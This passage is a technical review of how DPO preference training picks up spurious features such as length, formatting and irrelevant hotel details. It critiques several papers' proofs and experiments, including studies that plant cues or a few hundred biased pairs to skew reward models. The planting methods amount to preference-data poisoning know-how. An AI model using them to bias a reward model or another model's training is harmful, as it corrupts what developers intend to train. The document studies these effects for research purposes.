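Even a perfect adjustment would not remove length bias. An intervention that sets the response also sets its length, so an annotator's preference for long answers is part of the causal effect that the method tries to recover. Le and colleagues call an influence causal if it changes the label, while Moya and colleagues call a feature causal if it makes the response better.

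### Qualities that the learner cannot observe well

Suppose that judges assess accuracy perfectly and care about nothing else, but the learner's measure of accuracy contains as much random error as signal, while length is easy to measure. DPO then learns a weight of 0.11 on accuracy and 0.24 on length. The labels are as sound as before, but length now helps to predict them, because a long response with a middling accuracy measurement is probably more accurate than measured. The weight on length becomes harmful only when longer responses no longer tend to be more accurate.

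This is probably the most realistic way for careful labels to produce spurious weight. A language model can represent the length of an answer about sourdough much more reliably than whether the answer is true.

In Moya and colleagues' neural-network experiment, a spurious shortcut feature measures quality more precisely than the causal features do, although they present the experiment as a test of whether the linear mechanisms persist. Each item has a hidden quality $q$, and a Bradley–Terry judge's preferences depend only on $q$. The network's inputs mix ten causal features, a set of spurious features and the shortcut. Each causal feature equals $q$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, while the shortcut equals $6q$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the errors are independent, averaging all ten causal features gives $q$ to within about 0.3, while the shortcut alone gives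 it to within 0.025. A network that predicts the labels as well as possible should therefore rely on the shortcut. The experiment does not test what a learner would do if it could observe quality without noise.

In the extreme case, the learner has no measure of a quality that judges value. Suppose judges also give a weight of 0.2 to clarity, which is unrelated to accuracy but has a correlation of 0.3 with length. Without a feature for clarity, the model gives length a weight of 0.17 as a substitute. The weight on accuracy falls from 0.40 to 0.27, because rewarding length already partly rewards accuracy.

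Gopalan and colleagues call DPO misspecified when the policy cannot represent the true reward, and they construct a small example in which misspecification reverses a preference. Three responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one adjustable number $\theta$ and gives the responses, in that order, probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference policy has $\theta = 0$, so it chooses each response a third of the time.

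One can think of the policy's only feature as length. The first response is long, the second short, and the third in between. If nearly all the comparisons are between the long response and the medium-length one, DPO raises $\theta$ because the long one usually wins. This also makes the short response less likely, although it is the best of the three. With $\beta = 1$, its probability falls from 33 per cent to 9 per cent, and the average reward drops from 2 to about 1.85.

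If most comparisons are instead between the long and the short response, $\theta$ falls and the policy ranks the best response first. Both outcomes occur with unlimited data and Bradley–Terry labels based on the true rewards. A well-specified model would learn the same weights from either set of pairs, but here the result depends on the choice of pairs.

The example also limits the earlier equivalence between DPO and RLHF, which assumed that the reward model and the policy use the same features. A separate reward model could score the three responses correctly. Gopalan and colleagues point out that optimising the same one-parameter policy against those scores would increase the average reward, whereas DPO reduced it.

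Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable term to the implicit reward of each training response. A penalty keeps these terms to reward differences that would not change RLHF's final policy, so they can account for whatever the policy cannot represent. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and tested how well it ranked pairs from the RewardBench 2 benchmark. DPO improved accuracy over the base model by 14 per cent, and AuxDPO by 32 per cent. This suggests that misspecification matters in real language models, but the comparison does not separate the effect of spurious features from that of other things a policy may fail to represent.

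### Features that never vary separately

If length always equals accuracy, the data determine only the sum of the two weights, as with the sourdough pairs. Gradient descent from zero then divides the 0.4 equally between them.

The same thing happens in the five-item simulation of reward learning by Moya and colleagues, where one causal feature always coincides with the spurious one. The causal feature has a true weight of 0.1 and the spurious feature has a true weight of zero, but training from zero weights gives each of them 0.05. The choice of items is enough to explain the spurious weight, without mean bias or leakage.

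Few real features coincide exactly. When they nearly coincide, the data determine the weights, but training can take a very long time to find them. In the linearised equations, at a correlation of 0.99, errors in how the weight is split between accuracy and length shrink about 200 times more slowly than errors in the total weight.

### Training that ends too soon

Even with judges who care only about accuracy, length gains weight at the start of training. The first gradient step is proportional to $(0.2, 0.16)$, so the weight on length rises almost as fast as the weight on accuracy. In the linearised equations, the weight on length peaks at 0.14, when the weight on accuracy is 0.23, and then falls slowly back to zero. The fall is slow because only pairs in which accuracy and length disagree can separate their effects, and at a correlation of 0.8 few pairs disagree strongly.

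In *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that there is no such return. They study language models that recommend products, where an "environmental" factor such as an item's popularity can correlate with users' choices. Their proposition is that the environmental feature's weight grows at every step if winners have more of the feature on average. The proof uses the gradient for that weight, which is $-\beta$ times the average of $w\,\Delta f_E$, where $\Delta f_E$ is the winner's lead on the feature and $w$ is again the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. Zhao and colleagues reason that $w$ is always positive and $\Delta f_E$ is positive on average, so the product must also be positive on average.

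That inference fails because $w$ differs between pairs. It is largest for pairs the model ranks wrongly, and once the feature has gained weight, the winner in those pairs often has less of it. In the accuracy-and-length example, the average lead on length stays at 0.16 throughout, yet the weight on length returns to zero. The proof also assumes a constant gradient to conclude that the weight grows in proportion to the number of steps. It establishes only the direction of the first step from the reference policy.

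Zhao and colleagues also observed that DPO made their recommenders favour popular items more and obscure ones less. That finding does not depend on the proof, and any of the other conditions in the table could explain it.

Of Moya and colleagues' set-ups, BT_causal comes closest to having judges who ignore spurious features and a learner with exact access to the causal ones. Its population optimum has zero spurious weight. During training, the spurious norm overshoots and then drifts down, as it should if it is heading to zero. The researchers attribute what remains at the end to large margins, but unfinished training explains it at least as well. With a correlation of 0.8, unit variances and the paper's learning rate and $\beta$, the linearised equations put the weight on length at 58 per cent of its peak after 15,000 steps, and large margins would slow the decline further. Sampling error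 alone would account for a norm of roughly 0.1. A much longer run on much more data would show whether anything else remains.

Limiting the size of the weights has a similar effect to stopping early. If their norm cannot exceed 0.2, half the norm needed in the example, DPO learns weights of 0.17 on accuracy and 0.10 on length. Under a tight limit, a model gets larger margins on most pairs by spreading its weight over two correlated features than by putting it all on one. Ridge regularisation, which penalises the squared weights, encourages the same spreading.

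Such a limit may explain the spurious weight in the simulation that Moya and colleagues use to study deployment. Their setup has labels that depend only on causal features, a correlation of 0.75, a weight vector with a norm of at most 1 and a ridge penalty of 0.0001. When the spurious features change sign at test time, accuracy falls just below chance, so the model must rely on them heavily. The ridge penalty is much too weak to cause this. The norm limit could matter if the judge's own weights have a norm above 1, but its effect depends on how the features are related. If each spurious feature is correlated with one causal feature, with equal variances, the limit can raise a spurious weight to at most three-quarters of the weight on the matching causal feature, and accuracy would stay above chance. Accuracy could fall below chance if all five spurious features were instead correlated with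 overall utility.

A simpler possibility is that the labels in this simulation depend on all the features, including the spurious ones, in which case the model has again learned what the judge rewards. The paper describes its linear data this way in general but lists causal-only labels for this simulation, and it does not resolve the conflict.

### Whether spurious weight requires wrong labels

Moya and colleagues write that misgeneralisation can occur in preference optimisation "even without objective misspecification", that is, even when nobody has mislabelled the data. This is correct if the learner measures quality poorly, if features never vary separately or if training ends too soon, but correlation alone is not enough to cause misgeneralisation. If judges respond only to quality, the learner puts no weight on spurious features when it measures features exactly, the features vary separately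 enough and training is complete.

Bradley–Terry judges make mistakes, about four times in ten in the accuracy-and-length example. These errors average out over many comparisons because the judges are as likely to favour the shorter of two equally accurate responses as the longer.

If the labels never favour the worse response, DPO has no finite optimal set of weights, because once the model ranks every pair correctly, it can always lower the loss by making all its weights larger. If the data also include many pairs of responses that are nearly equal in accuracy, and the more accurate one is sometimes longer and sometimes shorter, only weights on accuracy alone rank every pair correctly. Length's share of the total weight then shrinks towards zero as the weights grow. A real training run stops well before that, when length can still have a sizeable share.

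The paper's language-model experiment, in which a model chooses between hotels, uses labels of this kind, with the better hotel always preferred. But details such as lobby size are functions of the hotel's utility, so they vary almost in step with it, and the model trains on the data only once. Under those conditions, correct labels could not be expected to keep spurious weight at zero.

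## Why more data of the same kind does not help

Suppose a DPO model's population optimum puts some weight on length, whether because judges like long responses or because the learner measures accuracy poorly. More pairs from the same source will not remove that weight, because a larger dataset only brings the model closer to the same optimum. Whether the weight does harm depends on the pairs the model has to rank after training.

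### Shift error and estimation error

Call the training distribution $P$ and the deployment distribution $Q$. Moya and colleagues score a set of weights on deployment pairs by

$$J_Q(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\log\sigma(\beta\,\tilde\theta^\top\Delta\phi)\big]$$

This is the DPO loss with its sign reversed, so higher is better. Let $\hat\theta$ be the weights that training on $n$ pairs produces, $\theta_P$ the population optimum for the training distribution, and $\theta_Q$ the best weights for deployment. The deployment error is the amount by which $\hat\theta$ falls short of $\theta_Q$, and it splits into two parts:

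$$J_Q(\theta_Q) - J_Q(\hat\theta) = \underbrace{J_Q(\theta_Q) - J_Q(\theta_P)}_{\text{shift term}} + \underbrace{J_Q(\theta_P) - J_Q(\hat\theta)}_{\text{estimation term}}$$

The shift term compares two sets of weights that do not depend on $n$. More data can change only the estimation term, which is the cost of having a finite sample. Moya and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

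$$J_Q(\theta_Q) - J_Q(\hat\theta) \;\le\; \text{shift term} + G_Q\,\Gamma_n + \frac{\kappa}{2}\,\Gamma_n^2, \qquad \Gamma_n = 2\beta\sqrt{\frac{2(d + \log(1/\delta))}{n}} + B\sqrt{\lambda}$$

Here $\Gamma_n$ bounds how far the trained weights can be from $\theta_P$. It depends on the number of features $d$, the largest allowed change in the weights $B$, and the strength of the ridge penalty $\lambda$. $G_Q$ is the slope of the deployment objective at $\theta_P$, and $\kappa$ compares the curvature of the objective at deployment with its curvature in training. In the paper's simulation, which has ten features, $\Gamma_n$ falls from 0.73 with 200 pairs to 0.06 with 50,000. About 0.01 of that 0.06 comes from the ridge penalty and would remain with any number of pairs.

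For the bound, the paper assumes that feature differences have a length of at most 1, which is only a choice of units. It also assumes that the weights stay within a distance $B$ of the reference policy's, so no margin can exceed $\beta B$, and that margins are small enough that the curvature of the loss stays close to its value at zero. The paper takes the limit $\Gamma_n$ from earlier statistical work and assumes that it applies here.

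The remaining assumption, called geometry transfer, is that $\kappa$ is finite. It matters because training data can leave some combinations of weights uncertain. If accuracy and length have a correlation of 0.8 in training, few pairs separate them, so the difference between their weights is hard to estimate. If the correlation is −0.8 at deployment, most pairs depend on that difference. In this case $\kappa$ is about 9, and with correlations of 0.99 and −0.99 it would be about 200. A shift can therefore amplify estimation errors as well as add an error of its own.

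Apart from the small part due to the ridge penalty, the estimation term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for large $n$, so halving it takes four times as many pairs. Without a shift, the slope $G_Q$ is zero at an optimum inside the limit $B$, and the bound shrinks faster, in proportion to $1/n$.

The theorem does not give the size of the shift term, which can be zero. It is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are the same, and also when Bradley–Terry judges care only about quality and the learner measures quality exactly, because the same weights are then best for any mix of pairs. A positive shift term need not come entirely from spurious weight. If short responses usually win at deployment, $\theta_Q$ uses length to predict the winner, and even a model that ignores length will do worse than $\theta_Q$.

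### Correlations that disappear, reverse or rotate

As long as the spurious correlation between length and preference is the same as in training, a model that uses length ranks new pairs slightly better than one that ignores it. More data from the same source is then worth collecting, because the only remaining error is estimation error.

To see what a shift does, Moya and colleagues use the expected margin, which has a causal and a spurious part:

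$$m_Q = \beta\,\tilde\theta_c^\top\mu_c^{(Q)} + \beta\,\tilde\theta_s^\top\mu_s^{(Q)}$$

If winners' average lead on the causal features stays the same, the objective changes by roughly $\frac{\beta}{2}\tilde\theta_s^\top(\mu_s^{(Q)} - \mu_s^{(P)})$. This change matters only if both factors are nonzero, and does harm only if their product is negative.

The table compares two models trained on the earlier dataset in which winners lead by 0.2 on both accuracy and length and the correlation is 0.8. DPO learns weights of $(0.22, 0.22)$ with access to length and $(0.40, 0)$ without it. The percentages assume normally distributed leads.

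| Length at deployment | Expected margin, weights (0.22, 0.22) | Pairs ranked correctly, weights (0.22, 0.22) | Pairs ranked correctly, weights (0.40, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.089 | 58.5% | 58.1% |
| Unrelated to accuracy or winning | 0.044 | 55.7% | 58.1% |
| Reversed | 0 | 50.0% | 58.1% |

When the correlation disappears, length no longer contributes to the margin on average, but the model still gives it weight, which adds noise to every comparison. In one of the paper's examples, correct code is mostly verbose in training but concise half the time in use, so the model underrates the concise solutions.

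When the correlation reverses, winners lead by 0.2 on accuracy and trail by 0.2 on length. The two contributions to the expected margin cancel, so the model does no better than chance. It would do worse than chance if it put more weight on length than on accuracy. Using length improved the model's performance by less than half a percentage point before the reversal, but reduces it by eight points afterwards.

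A correlation can rotate only if there are at least two spurious features. Their contribution to the expected margin is then

$$\beta\,\|\tilde\theta_s\|\,\|\mu_s^{(Q)}\|\cos\psi$$

where $\psi$ is the angle between the learned spurious weights and the winners' average spurious leads at deployment. Suppose a model has learned equal weights on length and agreement. If winners in a new setting are longer but contradict the user equally strongly, the angle is 90 degrees and the two contributions cancel. Neither feature helps on average, though both still add noise. For a given size of lead, the worst case is an angle of 180 degrees, which is a full reversal.

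The expected margin is only a rough guide to harm. At the linearised equilibrium, the second-order term it omits is half as large as the term it includes. The expected margin can also stay the same when the data shift. In the earlier dataset where winners and losers were equally long, DPO learned weights of $(1.11, -0.89)$. If the correlation between accuracy and length goes from 0.8 to −0.8 while the average leads stay the same, the expected margin stays at 0.22, but the share of pairs ranked correctly falls from 64 to 55 per cent. "No shift" therefore has to mean that both the averages and the correlations between features stay the same.

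### Simulations with growing datasets

Moya and colleagues test the split on log-linear models with five causal and five spurious features. They train on between 200 and 50,000 pairs, with 20 random seeds, and test each model on 20,000 pairs like those in training and 20,000 in which the spurious features change sign. As the training set grows, accuracy rises slightly on the familiar pairs but levels off just below chance on the reversed pairs. The distance between the trained weights and the population optimum shrinks at the expected rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$, but the deployment error settles at the value of the shift term and stays below the theoretical bound at every training-set size.

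The error settles at the shift term because that term is defined as the error of the weights to which training converges. The simulation mainly confirms the convergence rate and shows that the bound holds at practical sample sizes. It is less informative about why the model puts weight on spurious features, because the paper gives conflicting descriptions of how the labels were generated.

The neural-network experiment departs further from the theory, and its shortcut feature is unusually precise. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* reports that accuracy with the spurious correlations reversed stays around 25 per cent as the training set grows from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the network mostly ranks the reversed pairs by their spurious features.

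More pairs also meant more training in this experiment. With eight passes over the data in batches of 1,024, the smallest training set allows about 16 updates and the largest about 1,000. The plateau persists through this sixtyfold increase in both data and training, so undertraining is unlikely to explain it. Because the shortcut was the best predictor available, moving closer to the optimum should not make the network rely on it less. The experiment shows that a nonlinear learner can plateau in this way, but not how often real preference data contain such a shortcut.

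Nobody has tested whether the plateau occurs in the paper's language model. Every run in the hotel experiment used 5,000 ordinary pairs. The paper nonetheless concludes that increasing data alone does not remove spurious reliance in language models, and the post argues the same from the theorem and the neural network. The extrapolation is plausible, but a model that has made a single pass through 5,000 pairs may be far from its population optimum, in which case more pairs could raise or lower its spurious weight.

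### The same number of pairs from different sources

If the problem is the dataset's source rather than its size, changing the source while keeping the size fixed should make a difference. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, from October 2026, describes such a comparison. The researchers started with a public dataset of responses written by many models and judged by a language model. They kept the prompts but generated new responses from one fixed pair of models, always labelling the larger model's response as the winner. Each training run lasted 1,000 steps of 128 pairs.

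The researchers also prove why a fixed pair creates a bias that does not average out. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in a fraction $p_c$ of its responses and the smaller one in a fraction $p_r$. Someone who looks only for bullet points, and guesses when both responses or neither has them, will pick the winner with probability

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|$$

Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 80 per cent of its responses and the smaller model in 30 per cent. Choosing the response with bullet points, and guessing when both or neither has them, would identify the larger model's response 75 per cent of the time, whether the dataset has a thousand pairs or a million. The bias can also be stronger than the overall rates suggest. If the larger model uses more bullet points than the smaller one in mathematics and fewer in coding, the differences may cancel across the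 dataset, but a model that sees the prompt can still learn both patterns.

For some pairs of generators, length was a strong clue to the winner. When Qwen3 4B was paired with Qwen3 0.6B, the winner was longer 82 per cent of the time, by a median of 510 characters. In the original dataset, the winner was longer 55 per cent of the time, and the median difference was 64 characters. The OLMo 2 pairs had almost no difference in length, but formatting still indicated which model wrote each response. On grade-school mathematics problems, a simple classifier given only formatting features, such as bold text and answer markers, scored 83 per cent for one OLMo 2 pair and 100 per cent for another pair of generators. The score is the chance that the classifier rates a random winner above a random loser, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

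Models learned to tell winners from losers much more easily on single-pair data. Their reward accuracy during training, the share of pairs in which the winner has the higher implicit reward, was about 27 per cent higher than on the original data. But they improved less on benchmarks of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction-following. Across six trained models, the original data raised the average score by 2.2 points, while data from the two Qwen3 models lowered it by 0.4. The researchers repeated the comparison with other generators for four of these models. They also drew responses from nine generators and used the generators' benchmark scores, instead of a judge, to decide which response should win.

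| Trained model | Single pair (average of five pairs) | Nine generators, no judge | Original data, with judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Using more generators closed about a third of the gap to the original data for the first two models, a sixth for Qwen1.5 4B and none of it for Mistral. Most of the original data's advantage must therefore come from something else, such as the judge. The gains were also uneven. Qwen1.5 4B improved by 9.1 points on instruction-following but lost 3.1 on grade-school mathematics. Some of the smaller differences may be noise, since a single problem on one coding benchmark is worth 0.6 points.

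High learning rates often made models much worse when the training data came from a single pair of models, so the researchers also tried lower rates. Some of the near-zero changes in performance may therefore come from models that training barely altered. A fixed pair can still work, as preference pairs from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B improved the Olmo 3 reasoning model.

The study is good evidence that the source of the pairs matters at a fixed dataset size. The evidence that spurious features are responsible is more circumstantial. The researchers did not test whether changing a response's formatting or length changed its implicit reward, which they considered impractical for such a varied dataset. They also did not vary the number of pairs, so the claim that the bias persists as data grow rests on the proof.

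### When more data would help

More pairs from the same source do help when the population optimum is good but the sample is too small to find it. Suppose judges care only about accuracy, and accuracy and length have a correlation of 0.99. The right weight on length is then zero, but few pairs can reveal this. For small margins and $\beta = 1$, the standard error of the weight on length is about

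$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{n(1-\rho^2)}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation. With 1,000 pairs, that is 0.45, larger than the weight of 0.40 that accuracy should get in the earlier example. With 100,000 pairs it is 0.045. At a correlation of 0.8, about 5,500 pairs would give the same precision. If the two features never differ, no number of pairs is enough, as in the paper's five-item simulation of reward learning, where the error under a shift persists.

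More pairs can also help when a model sees each pair only once, because the model can train for longer. If judges care only about accuracy and the model's weight on length is past its early peak, longer training reduces that weight further.

If the population optimum itself is bad, the new pairs have to come from a different source. For the earlier dataset that produced weights of $(0.22, 0.22)$ on length and accuracy, ten times as many pairs of the same kind would leave the weight on length at 0.22. If one pair in ten came from a source where the relation between length and accuracy is reversed, that weight would fall to 0.11. With equal numbers of pairs from both sources, it would fall to zero and the weight on accuracy would rise to 0.40.

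Developers can construct such pairs deliberately by finding cases where the better response is shorter or contradicts the user. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* calls these aimed preferences and notes that they work only for features someone has thought of and can measure, and that using too many overcorrects. In the example, the weight on length becomes negative once reversed pairs make up more than half of the data.

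Data from a new source does not necessarily reduce a bias. Adding generators weakens a bias in mathematics only if different models write the winning mathematics responses. If the pool always uses one pair of models for mathematics and another for coding, the bias in each domain remains. If stronger models generally write longer answers, a larger pool of models will not remove the correlation between length and winning.

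## Experiments that plant a correlation in the training data

The generator comparison in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* changed several features at once, so it could not show which of them misled the model. To isolate one feature, other researchers plant a spurious one in the training pairs and test the model on pairs where it no longer predicts which response is preferred. If the test pairs are otherwise unchanged, a drop in accuracy shows that the model relies on the planted feature.

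### Hotels with irrelevant details

Moya and colleagues built such a test from invented hotels. A formula gives each hotel a true value based on its price, distance, star rating and amenities, and the hotel with the higher value is always preferred. Seven other details are not in the formula: street number, floor number, building age, renovation year, chain tier, lobby size and number of employees. In training, these details follow the hotel's true value with a correlation strength of 0.99, so better hotels almost always have newer buildings, larger lobbies and more staff.

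The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on 5,000 pairs with ordinary DPO. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. In tests of 2,000 pairs each, the model chose the better hotel 92 per cent of the time when the seven details still correlated with true value, 74 per cent when they were unrelated to it, and 64 per cent when the best hotels had the oldest buildings and smallest lobbies.

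The 28-point fall shows that the model relies on the irrelevant details. But it also uses the causal ones, because it got 64 per cent of the reversed pairs right, and a model that ranked hotels by the seven irrelevant details alone would get almost all of them wrong. In the log-linear picture, the causal part of the margin outweighed the reversed spurious part in about 64 per cent of pairs. The result is unlikely to be luck, since five runs with different random seeds averaged 64.1 per cent with a standard deviation of about 3 points.

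Some of this causal knowledge may predate the DPO training. The prompt describes both hotels, and Llama could probably pick the better one for the user more often than chance before training on any of the pairs. The paper reports no score for the model before DPO.

One of the published figures also needs correcting. For the test with unrelated details, the paper reports accuracy of 74.5 per cent for hotel A, 77.8 per cent for hotel B and 74.0 per cent overall. The overall figure should lie between the other two, probably near 76 per cent.

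### Models that follow the planted details

In their follow-up paper, Moya and colleagues redesigned the task so that each response is the full profile of one hotel. The model is correct if the better hotel has the higher implicit reward. The implicit reward measures change from the reference policy, so preferences Llama already had don't count. The planted correlation is also looser. With probability 0.85, all seven details follow a hotel's true value, and otherwise each takes a random level.

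The researchers again trained on 5,000 pairs, and tried a larger model, Qwen3-4B, in a single run. The three tests use the same hotels and labels and differ only in the seven details.

| Task and model | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hotel task, Llama 1B | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Second hotel task, Llama 1B | 97.8% | 73.4% | 30.5% |
| Second hotel task, Qwen3 4B | 96.1% | 60.9% | 12.7% |

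If a model used only the seven details, reversing them would reverse its choices, and its scores in the first and last columns would add up to about 100. They add up to 156 in the first task. In the second, they add up to 128 for Llama and 109 for Qwen, so Qwen ranked the hotels almost entirely by details that do not matter.

The looser correlation produced more reliance on the planted details, and the change in scoring could account for part of the difference. The details are also legitimately useful in the second task. A hotel's true value now includes a random component that its profile doesn't state, and the seven details partly reveal this component because they are correlated with the total value. They therefore provide information about quality that price, distance and stars don't, much as length did in the earlier example where the learner had no feature for clarity.

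This reason is weak, however. The random component is small compared with the gap between the two hotels in a pair, and Llama ranked 95 per cent of reversed pairs correctly once its training data included enough ties, so the visible causal details are nearly sufficient to rank the hotels. A likelier explanation is that the planted details are easier to use. All seven usually favour the same hotel, whereas price, distance and stars can conflict, and the model has to learn how to weigh them.

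The follow-up also tests reliance directly by replacing a hotel's seven details with those of another hotel and comparing the implicit rewards of the two versions. Both versions have the same true value, but the typical (root-mean-square) margin between them was 5.2 for Llama, which corresponds to an implied preference of more than 99 per cent. Margins this large are far outside the local regime.

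Invented hotels are an artificial subject, so the researchers ran a similar experiment on real chatbot responses. They took pairs of one safe and one unsafe response from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset with safety labels. The safe response is always the preferred one. They then inserted up to eight small blue diamond emojis into each response, and the safe response got more of them in about 97.5 per cent of training pairs.

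A rule that only counted diamonds would therefore be right 97.5 per cent of the time. Llama, trained on 5,000 of these pairs, scored 96.1 per cent on new pairs of the same kind, but 71.1 per cent when a coin toss decided which response got more diamonds. Counting alone would have scored 50 per cent on that test, so the model had learned something about safety too. Deleting every diamond from a safe response without changing its words typically changed its implicit reward by 4.5.

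### DPO against supervised fine-tuning and KTO

These experiments show that DPO can learn a planted cue, but they do not show whether other training methods would do better. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the winning responses, and Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single responses marked as good or bad.

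The researchers trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on nine datasets, each with an artefact planted in 10 or 90 per cent of the examples. Some artefacts add a cue to the winning responses, such as a date. Others make the training data unusually narrow, for instance by keeping every correct answer to a maths problem between 1 and 5. The researchers then measured how often the trained models answered a broader set of questions correctly. The table gives the average accuracy across the three model sizes, first with 10 and then with 90 per cent of examples affected.

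| Task and artefact | Supervised fine-tuning | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: answers from 1 to 5 | 53.8 → 64.3% | 80.0 → 75.1% | 78.7 → 77.9% |
| Maths: certain words in winners | 55.1 → 56.7% | 80.2 → 80.7% | 77.5 → 78.1% |
| Passage questions: certain words in winners | 46.6 → 46.9% | 31.1 → 30.6% | 30.5 → 30.7% |
| Passage questions: dates in winners | 39.9 → 42.3% | 30.4 → 31.7% | 31.1 → 30.2% |
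| Passage questions: answers late in the passage | 43.9 → 32.0% | 30.2 → 29.0% | 30.5 → 30.1% |
| Passage questions: winners all "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8% | 30.7 → 20.0% | 30.9 → 28.4% |
| Instructions: three-word vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9% | 38.4 → 39.9% | 40.1 → 37.1% |
| Instructions: word limit, fixed sentence ending | 0 → 0% | 0.1 → 0.2% | 3.9 → 4.2% |
| Instructions: banned word, fixed sentence ending | 0 → 0% | 0.2 → 0.6% | 11.9 → 13.3% |

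DPO was the steadiest of the three methods. Its average accuracy never fell by more than 3 points, whereas supervised fine-tuning lost 36 points on the "no answer" dataset and KTO lost 11. Supervised fine-tuning lost so much because a model trained to imitate "no answer" nine times out of ten will start to give that response indiscriminately.

Shuieh and colleagues suggest that preference-based methods may be more vulnerable to surface cues when answering questions about a passage. DPO scores lower than supervised fine-tuning on most of the datasets for this task, but the gap is about as large when only 10 per cent of examples contain the artefact. The planted correlation is therefore unlikely to be the cause of the gap.

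DPO's steadiness may also mean that training changed the models very little. The DPO runs made one pass through the data, while supervised fine-tuning made three passes at nearly seven times the learning rate. Without scores for the untrained models, it's hard to tell whether DPO is robust or the training was too light to have much effect.

Accuracy is also an indirect measure of reliance. A model that had learned to put a needless date in every answer could still get full marks if the answers were correct. Some of the artefacts may not be spurious either. In the paper's example from the date dataset, the question asks when a motorcycle racer made his debut, so the date is the answer. The study gives no sign that DPO is worse than the alternatives, but it doesn't show that DPO ignored the planted cues.

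### Format biases from a few hundred pairs

In the hotel and emoji tasks, the winner is always the better response. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, instead planted a bias in the labels. They began with pairs from UltraFeedback and deleted every pair that contained the format under study, either bold text or lists. They then added a small number of pairs in which the responses differed only in the format and the formatted one always won. They trained a reward model on the mixture, starting from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

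The reward model's bias was measured by scoring 200 responses with and without the format. An unbiased model would prefer the formatted version about half the time.

| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Bold version preferred | List version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

A share of 0.7 per cent is at most about 500 pairs, or roughly one in each training batch of 128. The linear theory explains why so few are enough. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs are planted, and that a formatting feature differs by 1 in those pairs and by 0 in all the others. Its average lead is $\varepsilon$, its second moment is also $\varepsilon$, and it has no correlation with any other feature because the planted responses are otherwise identical. With $\beta = 1$, the formula for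 the population optimum gives it a weight of

$$2 \times \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon} = 2$$

The share of planted pairs cancels, so in this approximation a tiny share eventually produces the same bias as a large one. A smaller share only slows the weight's growth during training.

This result depends on deleting all the other formatted responses. If formatting also differed in 10 per cent of ordinary pairs, where it was unrelated to quality and to winning, the weight would be $2\varepsilon/(\varepsilon + 0.1)$, which is only 0.13 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.7 per cent. Zhang and colleagues show that a reward model can learn a bias from very few examples when nothing in the data contradicts it. This does not show that a few careless annotators could create the same bias in a dataset with many formatted winners and losers.

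In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) planted a cue that similarly lacked counterexamples, but in pairs where the responses also differed in quality. They added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to a random tenth of the winning responses in a dataset of about 700,000 pairs. Choosing the response with the phrase, and guessing when neither had it, would pick the winner only 55 per cent of the time. The reward model learned the cue anyway. When they added the phrase to random responses and had the reward model choose the best of 8 or 64, it favoured responses with the phrase more than a second reward model did, whose training data balanced such artefacts.

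### How biased rewards change what models write

A reward model's bias matters most when a language model learns from its scores or a developer uses it to select responses. The simplest of these uses is best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Zhang and colleagues applied this to Llama 3 with a reward model they had biased towards both bold text and lists. As n increased from 1 to 256, the share of chosen responses with bold text rose from 42.8 to 51.9 per cent, and the share with lists from 57.1 to 64.4 per cent. The reward model trained without the planted pairs also increased both shares, though generally by less.

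They also used the biased reward model to label responses for further training. They compared three methods: ordinary DPO, which labels one large batch of responses in advance; iterative DPO, which generates and labels new responses in each of three rounds; and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF.

| Model | Responses with bold text | Responses with lists |
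|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Ordinary DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

Iterative DPO produced about as much formatting after its first round, on 20,000 prompts, as ordinary DPO did on all 60,000. Tripling the data from the same source made little difference to the bias, but training on responses from the updated model increased it further. A slightly biased model uses the format in more of the next round's responses, so the reward model has more opportunities to reward it.

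The planted pairs may not have caused all of this. Zhang and colleagues report no iterative run with the untampered reward model, but they include for comparison an earlier model that other researchers had trained by iterative DPO from the same starting point, with a different reward model. That earlier model used bold text in 41.5 per cent of responses and lists in 48.7 per cent, so a reward model can encourage heavy formatting without deliberate planting.

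After the biased training, the model still did better on AlpacaEval 2, a standard benchmark. Its length-adjusted score rose from 10.2 per cent before preference training to 33.1 per cent after iterative DPO. Part of that gain may be real, but GPT-4 judges the benchmark, and when Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on pairs that differed only in bold text, it preferred the bold version 89.5 per cent of the time.

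### Natural cues and larger models

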